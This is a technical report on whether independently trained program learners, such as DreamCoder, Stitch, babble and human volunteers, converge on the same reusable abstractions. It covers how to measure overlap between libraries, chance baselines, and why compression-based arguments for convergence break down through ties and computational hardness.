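# Do independently trained program learners arrive at the same reusable abstractions?

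## What program learners are and how they invent abstractions

A program learner is a system, or a person, that solves tasks by finding programs or rules that produce the right behaviour. For example, a learner given a few jumbled lists of numbers and the same lists in order finds a sorting procedure, which should also work on other lists. Some program learners also keep parts of what they write, by defining a new function or relation from the pieces they already have, naming it, and using it again in later tasks. Such a definition is an abstraction, and a learner's collection of abstractions is its library. This report is about whether learners that work separately on similar tasks build the same abstractions.

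### Learning as a search

*Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) describes the usual set-up. A program learner receives a grammar, which defines the possible programs, and some examples of inputs with their correct outputs. It must find a program in the grammar that turns every input into its output. The learner can easily check a candidate by running it and comparing the results, but finding one that passes is hard because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their size.

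A program learner needs a starting language to search in, made up of primitives and rules for combining them. For lists, the primitives might include an operation that returns the first element, one that returns the rest, and one that puts an element on the front. The starting language also determines which solutions count as simple. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that builds its own library as it solves tasks. The system treats programs that are shorter in its current language as more probable before any examples are given. A general-purpose language can express every solution, but most of the interesting ones are long in it, so builders of program learners have usually designed a small language by hand for each kind of task.

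Length matters so much because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with it. Ellis and colleagues put the difficulty of a search at roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of plausible options at each step. Suppose the starting language has 12 functions and the shortest solution needs 32 function calls in a row. That makes about 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> sequences to consider. Adding a library of 20 functions raises the number of options at each step to 32, but if it also shortens the solution to five calls, only about 34 million sequences remain, which a computer can get through.

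Ellis and colleagues report that, with the library DreamCoder learned, a program for sorting lists takes five function calls, and the system finds it in under ten minutes. Written in the initial primitives, the same program takes 32 calls, and brute-force search would need more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it.

Dividing a task into stages can also reduce the amount of search. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) considers a task with S stages, each solvable with L symbols from a vocabulary of V. Searching for the whole solution at once means trying on the order of V<sup>SL</sup> candidates, while searching stage by stage means trying S · V<sup>L</sup>. With three stages of four symbols and a vocabulary of ten, that is a trillion candidates against thirty thousand. A learner can search stage by stage only if it can pose each stage as a separate problem.

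Large language models have changed the practice, because a model trained on code can supply a probability distribution over programs in an ordinary language such as Python. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses such a distribution in place of a hand-designed language. The approach works less well when the task requires a language unfamiliar to the model. On ARC, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, Hinnerichs and colleagues found that the language model's own proposals, restricted to the required grammar, solved 13% of the tasks, while a systematic search guided by those proposals solved 40%. Their system also finds fragments that appear at least twice in the proposals and adds each to the grammar as a single piece, creating a small, temporary library for that task.

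### How an abstraction arises

A pair of very easy tasks shows the whole process. The first is to double each element of a list, so that [1 2 3] becomes [2 4 6]. The second is to subtract one from each element, so that [1 2 3] becomes [0 1 2]. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in the conference paper on *DreamCoder*, show the solutions that their system finds when its starting language is close to bare. With plainer names for the primitives, they look like this:

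```
double each element:
(recur (λ (again list)
   (if (empty? list) nil
       (join (+ (first list) (first list))
             (again (rest list))))))

subtract one from each element:
(recur (λ (again list)
   (if (empty? list) nil
       (join (- (first list) 1)
             (again (rest list))))))
```

Here `first` returns the first element of a list, `rest` returns what follows it, `join` puts an element on the front, and `nil` is the empty list. The `λ` introduces a function and lists its inputs, and `recur` lets a function call itself under the name `again`. If the list is empty, the procedure returns the empty list. Otherwise, it computes a new first element and puts it in front of whatever the same procedure returns for the rest.

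A person can see that the two programs are the same apart from the bit in the middle. A search for identical chunks of code gets less out of them, because the difference sits deep inside, and because one program uses `(first list)` twice where the other uses it once. What helps is to rewrite each program without changing what it computes. In the first, `(+ (first list) (first list))` becomes `(f (first list))`, with `f` standing for "add the thing to itself". In the second, `(- (first list) 1)` also becomes `(f (first list))`, with `f` now standing for "take one away". Everything outside `f` is then identical, symbol for symbol, and the learner can cut it out and name it:

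```
map = (λ (f) (recur (λ (again list)
         (if (empty? list) nil
             (join (f (first list))
                   (again (rest list)))))))
```

The two solutions shrink to `(map (λ (z) (+ z z)))` and `(map (λ (z) (- z 1)))`. Programmers have long used this function, which they call `map`, to apply any function to every element of a list.

The rewriting step takes the most computation. A program has infinitely many equivalent forms, so Ellis and colleagues allow only rewritings within a few steps of the original, three in most of their experiments. The `map` example still has about 10<sup>14</sup> of these, which would take centuries to list. The system instead stores them in a structure that shares their common parts. This structure has about a million nodes and takes minutes to compute.

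The standard reason for the learner to name `map`, rather than one of the countless other fragments that the rewritings expose, is description length. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* explains the idea with strings of bits. A string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 can be described by a very short program that loops 2,500 times and prints 0001 each time. A string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Regularity makes short descriptions possible, so a learner can look for regularity by looking for short descriptions. The simplest version of the principle adds the length of a hypothesis to the length of the data when described with the help of that hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the smallest sum.

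For a library learner, the hypothesis is the library and the data are the programs. The description length is therefore the size of the library plus the size of the programs rewritten using it. If we count every name and number in the code above, except the inputs listed after each `λ`, the original programs have 14 and 13 symbols, or 27 in total. The definition of `map` has 12 symbols and the shortened programs have four each, so adding `map` reduces the total to 20. If doubling were the only task, adding `map` would increase the total from 14 symbols to 16, and a learner that minimized description length would not add it. Whether an abstraction is worth adding therefore depends on the other tasks the learner has to solve.

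An abstraction can also fail by being too general. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) gives three small arithmetic programs, each of which somewhere adds 3 to a product of two things. The paper's tool, Stitch, scores a candidate abstraction at roughly its size multiplied by the number of places where it applies. The pattern "3 plus anything" applies in four places but saves very little code in each. The pattern "3 plus the product of two things" applies in only three but saves more, so Stitch picks it.

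Once `map` is in the library, using it takes one symbol, like any primitive, and the learner can retry tasks it couldn't solve before. The solutions to those tasks supply material for further abstractions, which may call the earlier ones. This cycle of solving and compressing is called library learning. It also works for mathematics, where the reusable pieces are lemmas. *VeriBase* (2026) describes several such systems, including LEGO-Prover, which adds verified lemmas to a growing library and reuses them in later proofs.

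People do something similar. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) had 60 volunteers rebuild black-and-white patterns on a ten-by-ten grid from a few basic shapes and seven operations, such as overlaying two patterns or reflecting one. At any point, a volunteer could save a half-finished pattern as a "helper" and reuse it in later puzzles. The shapes and operations are a starting language and the helpers are a library, so researchers can compare a person's library with a machine's.

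### Programs made of rules

Inductive logic programming is a second, older line of work on the same problem. It also searches for a program, but the program is a logic program, which consists of facts and rules about relations. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) introduces the approach with an example about four people. Alice and Bob are Lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. This information is written as facts such as `lego_builder(alice)`, where `lego_builder` is a predicate, the name of a property or relation. Together the facts make up the background knowledge, which serves much the same purpose as the primitives of a starting language. The learner also receives examples to explain, in this case that Alice is happy and the other three are not.

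It then searches for a rule that covers the positive example and none of the negative ones. "Lego builders are happy" fails because of Bob, and "people who enjoy Lego are happy" fails because of Claire. Putting the two conditions together works:

```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". Background knowledge can include general operations as well as facts about individuals, and a rule can refer to itself. For example, a learner given predicates for the first element and the remainder of a list can learn two rules from a few words and their last letters. The first rule is that a letter comes last in a word if it is the first letter and nothing follows it. The second is that a letter comes last in a word if it comes last in the remainder. Together, these rules cover words of any length.

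Some of these learners may add a predicate of their own, a step that the field calls predicate invention. The textbook case is the grandparent relation. A learner that knows only `mother` and `father` can define a grandparent with four rules: the mother of a mother, the father of a mother, and so on. Cropper and Dumančić set this beside a shorter program:

```
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
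grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z).
```

The learner invented `inv`, which appears in neither the examples nor the background knowledge. Any reader will recognise it as "parent". The new program has three rules instead of four, and seven relational statements instead of twelve. As with `map`, naming a recurring pattern makes the whole program smaller.

An invented predicate's name is arbitrary, and Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, complain that labels such as `inv_1` and `inv_2` don't indicate which patterns they represent. Their system has a language model propose each new predicate with a meaningful name, then runs the definition on examples to see whether it behaves as intended. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in a later survey, also called *Inductive logic programming at 30*, point out that it is also unclear how many arguments an invented predicate should have,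 or in what order.

### The question

Take two learners, give them similar tasks, and let each build a library. Are the libraries the same, and in what sense?

Comparing names won't show whether two learners have the same abstraction, for the reason just given, and comparing the text of their definitions is not much better. *Functional Programming in Pattern-Match-Oriented Programming Style* (2020) assumes that most people, asked what `map` does, would say that it applies a function to each element of a list and returns the results. That description looks nothing like the recursive code above, although both describe the same function. In the grandparent example, suppose one learner invents "parent", another invents "child", which is the same relation with its arguments swapped, and a third invents nothing and writes out all four rules. All three give the same answers about grandparents. The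 first two have different predicates, but either can define the other's in a single short rule. The third has no library, so giving the same answers is not enough to show that learners have the same abstractions.

Program learners can be separate to different degrees. Many make random choices as they run, such as which tasks to attempt first or how to set the initial weights of a neural network that guides the search. A number called the seed fixes those choices. If two runs share their code, tasks and seed, the second is normally a copy of the first, so their agreement is uninformative. Changing the seed alone can change what a system learns. Ellis and colleagues found that the network guiding DreamCoder's search came to favour sums of the form 1 + (1 + 1) after some random initialisations and (1 + 1) + 1 after others. The two forms are equal in value, but such a preference affects which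 fragments recur in a learner's programs, and therefore what it can abstract. Two learners may also have different starting languages or different tasks, or one of them may be a person.

Some agreement will happen by luck, or because the starting language leaves few other abstractions to find. The term "convergence" is best kept for cases where separate learners arrive at matching abstractions more often than expected by chance.

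Convergence would matter to theories of concepts because it would be evidence that the tasks themselves favour certain ways of dividing up the world. These may include the new entities and relations of science, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats introducing them as a form of predicate invention. Convergence also bears on how much of a machine's vocabulary is already shared by the people who must understand AI systems, and how much they would have to learn. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) predicts that they will have to learn some of it by coining new words for concepts such as those behind the chess program AlphaZero's play.

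## When two learned abstractions count as the same

Suppose two learners work separately through a few hundred tasks about lists. Learner A ends with a library of one function, `fold`. Learner B ends with two, `map` and `sum`, where `sum` adds up a list of numbers. No function appears in both libraries, but the learners still have something in common, because `map` and `sum` are both special cases of `fold`.

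`fold` takes a function and a starting value. It puts the function in place of every `join` in a list and the starting value in place of the final `nil`. The list [1 2 3] is `(join 1 (join 2 (join 3 nil)))`, so folding it with `+` and 0 computes `(+ 1 (+ 2 (+ 3 0)))`, which is 6. Hutton, in *A tutorial on the universality and expressiveness of fold*, defines many familiar functions this way, and both of B's take only a line:

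```
fold = (λ (f start) (recur (λ (again list)
          (if (empty? list) start
              (f (first list) (again (rest list)))))))

map  = (λ (g) (fold (λ (x done) (join (g x) done)) nil))
sum  = (fold + 0)
```

Whether the two libraries count as the same depends on which differences one is willing to ignore.

### Same code and same behaviour

The strictest standard is identical code, apart from variable names. A machine can check this instantly, but the check can miss abstractions that behave the same and match ones that behave differently. *VisCurate* (Ishraq, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) studied libraries of image operations, such as cropping and blurring, after deliberately adding faults and duplicates to them. Many of the duplicates were wrappers, which only call another function. A wrapper behaves exactly like the function it calls but shares almost no code with it. In one library,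 25.7% of the pairs of copies made from different originals had byte-for-byte identical code, because the wrappers differed only in which function they called.

Unfolding the definitions deals with this. It means replacing every library name with its definition until only the starting language remains. If we do this to A's one-line `map` and fill in the arguments, we get:

```
(recur (λ (again list)
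   (if (empty? list) nil
       (join (g (first list)) (again (rest list))))))
```

This is the same `map` that came from the doubling and subtracting programs, except for the name of one variable. A machine can unfold any library in which no definition refers to itself. This includes libraries with recursive functions, if the recursion goes through a primitive such as `recur`, which unfolding does not expand.

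Functions that do the same thing can still look different after unfolding. Cao, Kunkel and colleagues (2022), in *BABBLE*, point out that 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 are both "something plus one", but a learner that compares only code will miss this unless it knows that addition works in either order. They also give an example of three polygon-drawing programs that total 208 symbols. A learner that compares only code can extract a function for drawing a polygon of any size, which reduces the total to 72. Some of the drawing steps scale a figure by one, which changes nothing. Without those steps the programs total only 196 symbols, but the same method now extracts a function for polygons of a fixed size and reduces the total only to 81. So a difference with no effect on the drawings can change the library. Cao and colleagues' tool avoids this by accepting equations, such as "a figure scaled by one is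 the same figure", and searching through the equivalent forms. Such a search can show that two functions are equal, but failing to find a match doesn't show that they differ.

Two functions are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input, even if their code differs. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of functions in a general-purpose language. For any program P, we can write one function that returns 0 immediately and another that runs P and then returns 0. These functions are equivalent exactly when P stops, so a general test of equivalence would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

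Many particular cases are easier. Hutton's tutorial uses a rule for identifying folds. If a function returns v on the empty list, and its value on any non-empty list is f applied to the first element and the function's value on the rest, then the function is `fold` with f and v. Checking these two conditions can prove two list functions equal. For example, it shows that summing a list and then adding one is the same as folding with `+` from 1.

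Restricted languages also make abstractions easier to compare. Cropper and Dumančić explain that the logic language Datalog trades some expressive power for decidability. You can therefore run two Datalog programs to completion on any finite set of facts and compare their answers, but if the rules are recursive, it is still impossible in general to decide whether the programs agree on every possible set of facts. Comparison is simpler still in the pattern puzzles of Hernandez Cano and colleagues, where a helper takes no inputs and produces a grid of 100 cells, so two helpers can be compared cell by cell.

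In most other cases researchers have to test on samples. Ishraq and colleagues ran pairs of image operations on 177 test images, at a range of settings, and judged each pair by the setting where the two differed most. An average could hide a real difference, since two kinds of blur may agree when the blur is slight and diverge when it is strong. They also collected 93 implementations of common operations from widely used packages. Published documentation listed 17 pairs as directly equivalent, but running them confirmed only ten. Sampling can prove that two functions differ but not that they are the same, because a difference that affects only certain inputs will go unnoticed unless the sample includes some of them.

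A slightly looser standard also ignores argument order, so that "parent" and "child" count as one relation. This adds little work to the comparison, because a function with three arguments has only six orders to try.

### Libraries that can define each other

Comparing functions one at a time fails when two learners have divided up the same work differently. *Naturally Embedded Query Languages* (Tannen, Buneman and Wong, 1992) starts from a small language for sets that includes something like `map`, the empty set and union, and considers adding one of six operations: intersection, difference, an equality test, a subset test, a membership test, or an operation that groups the rows of a table. Any one of the six can define the other five. For instance, difference can define intersection, because the intersection of S and T is S − (S − T). Six learners that started from this language could each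 invent a different operation, so that none of their inventions matched, and still be able to express exactly the same things.

Libraries like these are interdefinable, meaning each can express the other's abstractions in short definitions. If the starting language has recursion, a learner can write any function from the primitives alone, so any two libraries could define each other's functions if length didn't matter. The definitions therefore have to be shorter with the other library than with the primitives alone.

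For A and B, it does so in one direction only. If we count symbols as before, leaving out the inputs listed after each `λ`, `fold` shortens `map` from 12 symbols in the starting language to six, and `sum` from 11 to three. `fold` itself takes 11 symbols, and having `map` and `sum` doesn't shorten it.

If B loses `recur` and keeps its other primitives, it can't define `fold` at all. The easiest way to see this is to try appending one list to another. A can do it with `(fold join ys)`, which puts the elements of its input in front of the list `ys`. If both lists have n elements, the result has 2n. Now consider what B has. `map` returns a list of the same length as its input, `sum` returns a number, `rest` shortens a list, and `join` adds a single element. A program made from these can lengthen a list only by some fixed amount, however long the inputs are, so it fails once n is large enough.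 If B could define `fold`, it could append, so it can't define `fold`. (This assumes a typed language. Otherwise B could get recursion back by applying a function to itself.)

Tannen and colleagues found a similar gap for sets. The language they built around `map` is polynomially bounded, so the computation a program needs can't grow exponentially with the size of its input. But recursion over sets can construct every subset of a set, and a set of 30 elements has more than a billion subsets.

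A machine can look for short definitions by trying every one up to some length. It has to check whether each candidate behaves like the function it would replace, so the limits on testing extensional equivalence also apply here.

### Measuring overlap

Under the loosest standard, two libraries count as the same if they are equally useful on new tasks. Bowers and colleagues measured usefulness by learning up to ten abstractions from part of a collection of programs and seeing how much they compressed the rest, averaged over 50 random splits. A machine can calculate such a score for any fixed set of programs but can only estimate it for future tasks. A related question is whether there is a library that can express a solution to every task in a given set. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) proves that certain versions of this question are decidable.

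Equal usefulness, such as equal predictive accuracy, is weak evidence that two sets of learned abstractions are the same. *MOSS* (Liu and Mazumder, 2025) compares three algorithms that learn if-then rules for making predictions. Each learned nine rules from each of five splits of the same data. RuleFit's predictions were the most accurate, with an average R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), but none of its rules appeared in all five sets. Liu and Mazumder's own algorithm scored 0.83, and four of its rules appeared in all five sets. The third algorithm, SIRUS, scored 0.74, and two of its rules did.

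Researchers who study rule learners have a standard measure of overlap. *SIRUS* (2019) calls a rule learner stable if two independent samples of data lead to similar lists of rules, and measures similarity with the Dice–Sørensen index. This index is twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number of rules in both lists, so it runs from 0 to 1. Researchers still have to decide which rules count as shared. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (2020) points out that a learner has zero probability of picking exactly the same cut-off for a continuous quantity from two independent samples, so the paper groups cut-offs into ranges before comparing them.

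Work on library learning has mostly been less systematic. *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2023) gave the same starting language to DreamCoder and to LibT5, a variant in which a language model proposes the programs. DreamCoder learned 17 functions for a maze, 4 for the game Asterix and 15 for Space Invaders, while LibT5 learned 27, 8 and 23. The paper compared the libraries by counting and inspecting their functions. In the maze, LibT5's larger library contained more functions that did similar things, so the counts don't measure how much the libraries overlap. Hernandez Cano and colleagues report a significant overlap between the libraries of individual volunteers, but don't use an index to measure it. To compare people with models, they pooled the helpers that volunteers created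 most often, which filters out much of the variation between individuals.

The Dice–Sørensen index wouldn't be enough for libraries anyway. It gives `fold` against `map` and `sum` a score of zero, and it gives zero to any two of the learners with different set operations. A better measure would ignore names and one-to-one matches and use description length instead. Take the programs that A writes for tasks that neither learner saw while building its library. Write them out in the starting language, then rewrite them once with A's library and once with B's, and count the symbols each time. The measure is the share of A's saving that survives in B's library:

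(length in starting language − length with B's library) ÷ (length in starting language − length with A's library)

Suppose that the programs take 1,000 symbols in the starting language, 600 with A's library and 640 with B's. A's library saves 400 symbols and B's saves 360, so B's saving is 90% of A's, even if few of their functions match one to one.

The result depends on which programs A writes. If A adds up a list, `(fold + 0)` takes three symbols instead of 11, saving eight. B writes `sum`, which saves ten, so the score for that program is 125%. If A multiplies the elements of a list with `(fold × 1)`, it again saves eight, but B's library has nothing that shortens the program, so the score is zero. In the opposite direction, A's library saves 80% as many symbols as B does with `sum` and 60% as many as B does with `(map g)`. It therefore makes sense to report both directions instead of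 one number.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, it can favor a learner with a very large library, which might have a function for everything the other learner uses. Counting bits instead of symbols reduces this advantage, because picking out one function takes four bits in a library of 16 and ten bits in a library of 1,024. Second, the score depends on how well the rewriting works. If the rewriting fails to match programs because of superficial differences, like those in the polygon programs, the score will underestimate what B's library can do.

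In data mining, *Characterising the Difference* (Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes, 2007) used a similar measure to compare databases whose records are sets of items, such as the contents of shopping baskets. Its algorithm makes a codebook for each database, with short codes for combinations that it uses often. Vreeken and colleagues encoded each database with the other's codebook and divided the extra length by the length with its own codebook. For two classes of records in the Heart dataset, the result was 36% in one direction and 85% in the other. In the illustration above, it would be 40 extra symbols divided by 600, or about 7%. Vreeken and colleagues used one algorithm on different databases because they wanted to compare data, but a comparison of learners has to control for differences in the data.

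### Agreement by chance

A score of 90% means little until we know what an unrelated library would score, because some functions shorten almost any program.

One way to find out is to build libraries from random program fragments, with the same number and size of functions as B's library. Suppose that these reduce A's 1,000 symbols to 840 on average. They save 160 of the 400, so the chance score is 40%. B's 90% covers 50 of the remaining 60 percentage points, or about 83% of the possible improvement on chance. If random libraries reached 650 symbols, the chance score would be 87.5%, and B's 90% would be only slightly better. Generating many random libraries would also show how often one reaches 90%.

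Counting exact matches requires a chance baseline, as does matching features across neural networks. If two learners each choose k functions at random from N candidates, they will share k²/N on average. If each chooses ten, they will share an average of five when there are 20 candidates and 0.1 when there are 1,000.

To estimate how often people would agree by chance, we have to decide which helpers they could have saved. In the pattern puzzles, a random walk by Hernandez Cano and colleagues found 8,791 distinct symmetrical patterns and was still finding more when it stopped. Two people choosing from these at random would almost never save the same helper. But people save patterns they have just made while working toward targets that everyone sees in the same order, so they would probably agree on some even if they chose carelessly. A fairer baseline would be to save random steps from correct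 solutions. One of the study's computer models does this, although the researchers used it as a possible explanation of human choices, not as a baseline for overlap.

### How separate the learners are

Even with a good baseline, anything two learners share could explain why they agree. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what differs between them.

| What differs | What this helps to rule out as the reason for agreement |
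|---|---|
| Seed | One set of random choices |
| Task order | An early task that influenced everything after it |
| Task sample | A peculiarity of the particular tasks |
| Starting language | Primitives that make certain functions short |
| Algorithm | A preference in the method of search or scoring |
| Kind of learner | Something common to machines of one design |

Two runs of a program learner can differ even if they use the same seed. *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch* (2022) lists four sources of randomness in its system: the choice of target sequences, the initial weights of the neural network, noise in half of the searches, and changes in server speed. A seed can fix the first three but not the server speed, which affects the results because the searches have time limits. In three runs with the same parameters, the worst run solved 4% fewer tasks than the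 best. The runs solved similar numbers of tasks, but this doesn't show that they found the same programs.

Agreement between learners that differ in the later rows of the table is stronger evidence that the tasks themselves favour an abstraction, provided that the learners also differ in the earlier rows. To illustrate with made-up probabilities, suppose that two learners with the same starting language would agree on a function 90% of the time if the tasks favoured it, and 80% of the time if they didn't, because the language makes that function so easy to write. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that the tasks favour it by only 90/80, or about 1.1. If learners with different starting languages would agree 60% of the time if the tasks favoured the function and 5% of the time if they didn't, their agreement multiplies the odds by 12.

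Two learners can be less independent than they appear. DreamCoder and LibT5 search for programs in different ways, but Eberhardinger and colleagues used DreamCoder's method of extracting functions in both, so any agreement between the two libraries could come from that method. Copying can explain agreement even more simply. Ishraq and colleagues compared two packages of photo filters, one descended from the other, and found that 23 of their 25 shared filters gave identical outputs on every test image. Because of that descent, the match doesn't show whether photographs favour particular filters.

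Some systems keep an abstraction only if independent sources use it. *ReLay* (2026), which learns reusable functions for laying out analogue circuits, keeps a function only if at least three programs from three independent design groups use it. The rule is meant to record practices that designers share. It excludes the habits of a single group, but it can't exclude habits that all the groups picked up from the same textbooks.

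Measurement is also harder when the learners start with different languages. The programs no longer have a single length without a library, so they first need to be translated into a common language. One learner may also invent a function that the other has no reason to invent because it already has it as a primitive. The comparison should then include each learner's primitives as well as its library.

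Disagreement, by contrast, is more informative when the learners have more in common. If learners with different starting languages build different libraries, the languages may be responsible, and the tasks might still favour one set of abstractions. If two runs differ only in their random seeds and their libraries still can't be defined in terms of each other, the tasks, language and algorithm together did not determine the result.

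## Whether compression leads every learner to one library

A simple argument predicts that separate learners will build the same library. It has four premises:

1. The learners face the same regularities.
2. Each learner seeks the shortest total description of its programs and library.
3. The shortest description is unique, apart from the names in it.
4. Each learner's search finds that description.

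If all four premises hold, the learners must end with the same library, apart from the names of its functions. The argument doesn't depend on how a learner works inside, so it would apply to people as well as machines. Learners can also converge without always reaching identical libraries. They might agree often, or their libraries might be interdefinable, meaning that each library's functions can be defined using the other's. So if a premise is false, the argument no longer guarantees identical libraries, but some convergence is still possible.

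### What the learners minimize

The total in the second premise is the description length defined earlier, which adds the library to the rewritten programs. Cao and colleagues work out how much a single abstraction reduces this total. Suppose that its definition has s symbols, of which v are inputs that appear once each, and that the learner uses it in n places. Each use replaces s − v fixed symbols with one name, and the definition adds s symbols once. The reduction is therefore

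n(s − v − 1) − s

A five-symbol definition with one input saves three symbols per use, so it pays for itself on the second use.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues use a simpler score, multiplying the size of a helper by the number of programs that use it. This leaves out the length of the definition, so it can rank abstractions differently. A ten-symbol fragment that occurs once scores 10, and a four-symbol fragment that occurs once in each of two programs scores 8. But naming the ten-symbol fragment adds one symbol to the total length, while naming the four-symbol fragment saves two.

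Learners that minimize the full total can still weight symbols differently. Cao and colleagues' tool, babble, counts every symbol as 1. In their experiments with Stitch, Bowers and colleagues count each primitive or variable as 100 and each function application as 1. DreamCoder uses probabilities, so a primitive that appears often in its solutions adds less to the total than a rare one.

The way a learner scores candidate abstractions can change its library. Bowers and colleagues tested a Python version of Stitch, with a limited ability to rewrite programs, on functional programming exercises. It found four of five standard list functions. When the researchers rescored its candidates using DreamCoder's probabilities, it also found the fifth, `filter`, which keeps the elements of a list that pass a test.

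A learner must also decide which programs to count. Hernandez Cano and colleagues distinguish compressing the solutions a learner has already written from compressing those it expects to need, and their volunteers' helper functions fit the second better. Two learners with the same past solutions but different expectations would then minimize different totals.

### Same tasks, different programs

Learners given the same tasks may still have different regularities to compress, because each works from its own solutions. DreamCoder reduces this problem by keeping several solutions to each task. It scores an abstraction by the shortest solution to each task after rewriting with that abstraction. This lets it pick out the solutions that have most in common, but only from those it has found.

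Babble handles differences in spelling more directly, by accepting equations along with the programs. It stores the programs in a graph that groups equal expressions into classes. Each larger expression in the graph points to classes instead of particular expressions, so if one of the equations is x + y = y + x, a program that contains 1 + 3 also counts as containing 3 + 1. To find candidate abstractions, babble takes two classes and compares their expressions from the top down, keeping the symbols that match and putting an input wherever the expressions differ. Comparing 2 + 1 with 1 + 3 yields only x + y, but babble can also compare 2 + 1 with 3 + 1, which yields x + 1.

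The three polygon programs described earlier come from a set of 250 programs for drawing nuts and bolts. The useless scale-by-one steps have the same effect across this set. Without equations, babble compressed the original programs to 2,059 symbols. After Cao and colleagues removed the useless steps, the programs started out shorter, but babble compressed them only to 2,215 symbols. With seven equations, it compressed each version to 1,744 symbols. The useless steps therefore no longer affected how far babble could compress the programs, though equal totals don't prove that the two libraries match.

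Cao and colleagues suspect that the programs contained the useless steps because someone had generated them from hand-designed functions, such as one for a scaled polygon. If so, some of the regularity in the data came from a human library. A learner that finds the scaled polygon in such programs may be recovering a function that a person designed, and two learners may both find it for that reason.

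Equations don't make the first premise true in general, because people have to supply them, and learners with different equations will disagree about which programs are equivalent.

### Ties for the shortest description

The third premise fails even for very short strings. A learner could define X as `ab` and write the five-symbol string `abcab` as `XcX`, but the definition takes two symbols and the shortened string takes three, so the total is still five. A learner that names `ab` and one that names nothing would therefore both have a shortest description. Chen (2026), in *Exact Algorithms and Complexity of the Smallest Grammar Problem*, shows that such a tie always occurs when a two-symbol definition has exactly two uses. Chen breaks these ties by choosing the description with the fewest definitions, but another learner could follow a different rule.

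Ties can also occur between different abstractions. In one of the settings that Hernandez Cano and colleagues analyse, every program is a list of symbols of the same length, and a helper fixes the symbols in some positions. Suppose that the programs are (a, b, x), (a, b, y), (z, b, c) and (w, b, c), and that a helper can fix any positions of (a, b, c). Under the simpler score, three helpers tie:

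| Helper | Positions fixed | Programs it fits | Score | Score after adding (a, b, v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, _) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (_, b, c) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (_, b, _) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The three helpers also tie on the full total. If we write each program as a call such as `(f a b x)`, the four programs have 16 symbols. Each helper takes four symbols to define and saves four in the programs, so the total is 16 with any one of them or with none. Adding a fifth program, (a, b, v), breaks the tie. The total is then 18 with (a, b, _), 19 with (_, b, _), and 20 with (_, b, c) or no helper.

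More data doesn't always lead learners to choose the same helper when two are equally useful. Suppose that programs beginning with a, b and programs ending with b, c are equally common, and that each learner has 1,001 random examples and can keep one helper. A learner with more a, b programs in its sample will choose (a, b, _), and one with more b, c programs will choose (_, b, c). The helper (_, b, _) always scores halfway between them, so it is never chosen. Two learners with separate samples will therefore disagree half the time, and larger samples won't change that. If one kind of program is even slightly more common, sufficiently large samples will almost always lead both learners to the same helper.

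A larger library can also remove the tie. With three programs of each kind, the total is 24 symbols with no helper, 22 with any one of the three helpers, and 20 with both (a, b, _) and (_, b, c), so learners that can keep two helpers have a single best choice.

Sometimes the tied functions are closely related. Cao and colleagues give an example with two shortest solutions of 26 symbols each. Two of the programs contain the expressions `f(g(a) + g(a))` and `f(g(b) + g(b))`. A learner can define a function that includes `g` and takes `a` or `b` as its input, or a broader function that takes `g(a)` or `g(b)`. Including `g` makes the definition two symbols longer but each of the two uses one symbol shorter, so the totals tie. A third use with `g` would favour including it, while a program with something other than `g` in that position would favour the broader function. The narrower function can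 be defined in a short line using the broader one, but not the other way round.

### Whether the search finds it

Even a unique shortest description wouldn't help learners agree if they couldn't find it. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that deciding whether any single helper reaches a given score is NP-complete, even when every program is a flat list of symbols. Checking a proposed helper's score is easy, but an algorithm that always found the best helper in polynomial time would also solve a large family of other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

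The proof turns the programs into a table, with a row for each program and a column for each position. A tick means the program has the symbol a helper could fix there. Choosing a helper means choosing some columns, and the helper fits every row with ticks in all of them. Its score is the number of ticks in the resulting block. The three tied helpers above are two blocks of two by two and one column of four. Finding the largest block of ticks in any table was already known to be NP-complete. Any table can be turned into a set of programs by using a new symbol for each empty cell, so finding the best helper is at least as hard.

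Compressing a single string is also hard. Chen proves that finding the shortest set of definitions for a string is NP-complete even if the string contains only two different symbols. One of Chen's exact algorithms takes about 1.87<sup>n</sup> steps for a string of length n, ignoring smaller factors, or roughly 10<sup>27</sup> steps for 100 symbols. The hard part is choosing which fragments to name. Carrascosa, Coste and colleagues (2011), in *The Smallest Grammar Problem as Constituents Choice and Minimal Grammar Parsing*, show that once a learner has chosen the fragments, it can find the best way to use them in polynomial time. On a standard benchmark, their algorithms found descriptions up to 10% shorter than those from earlier methods.

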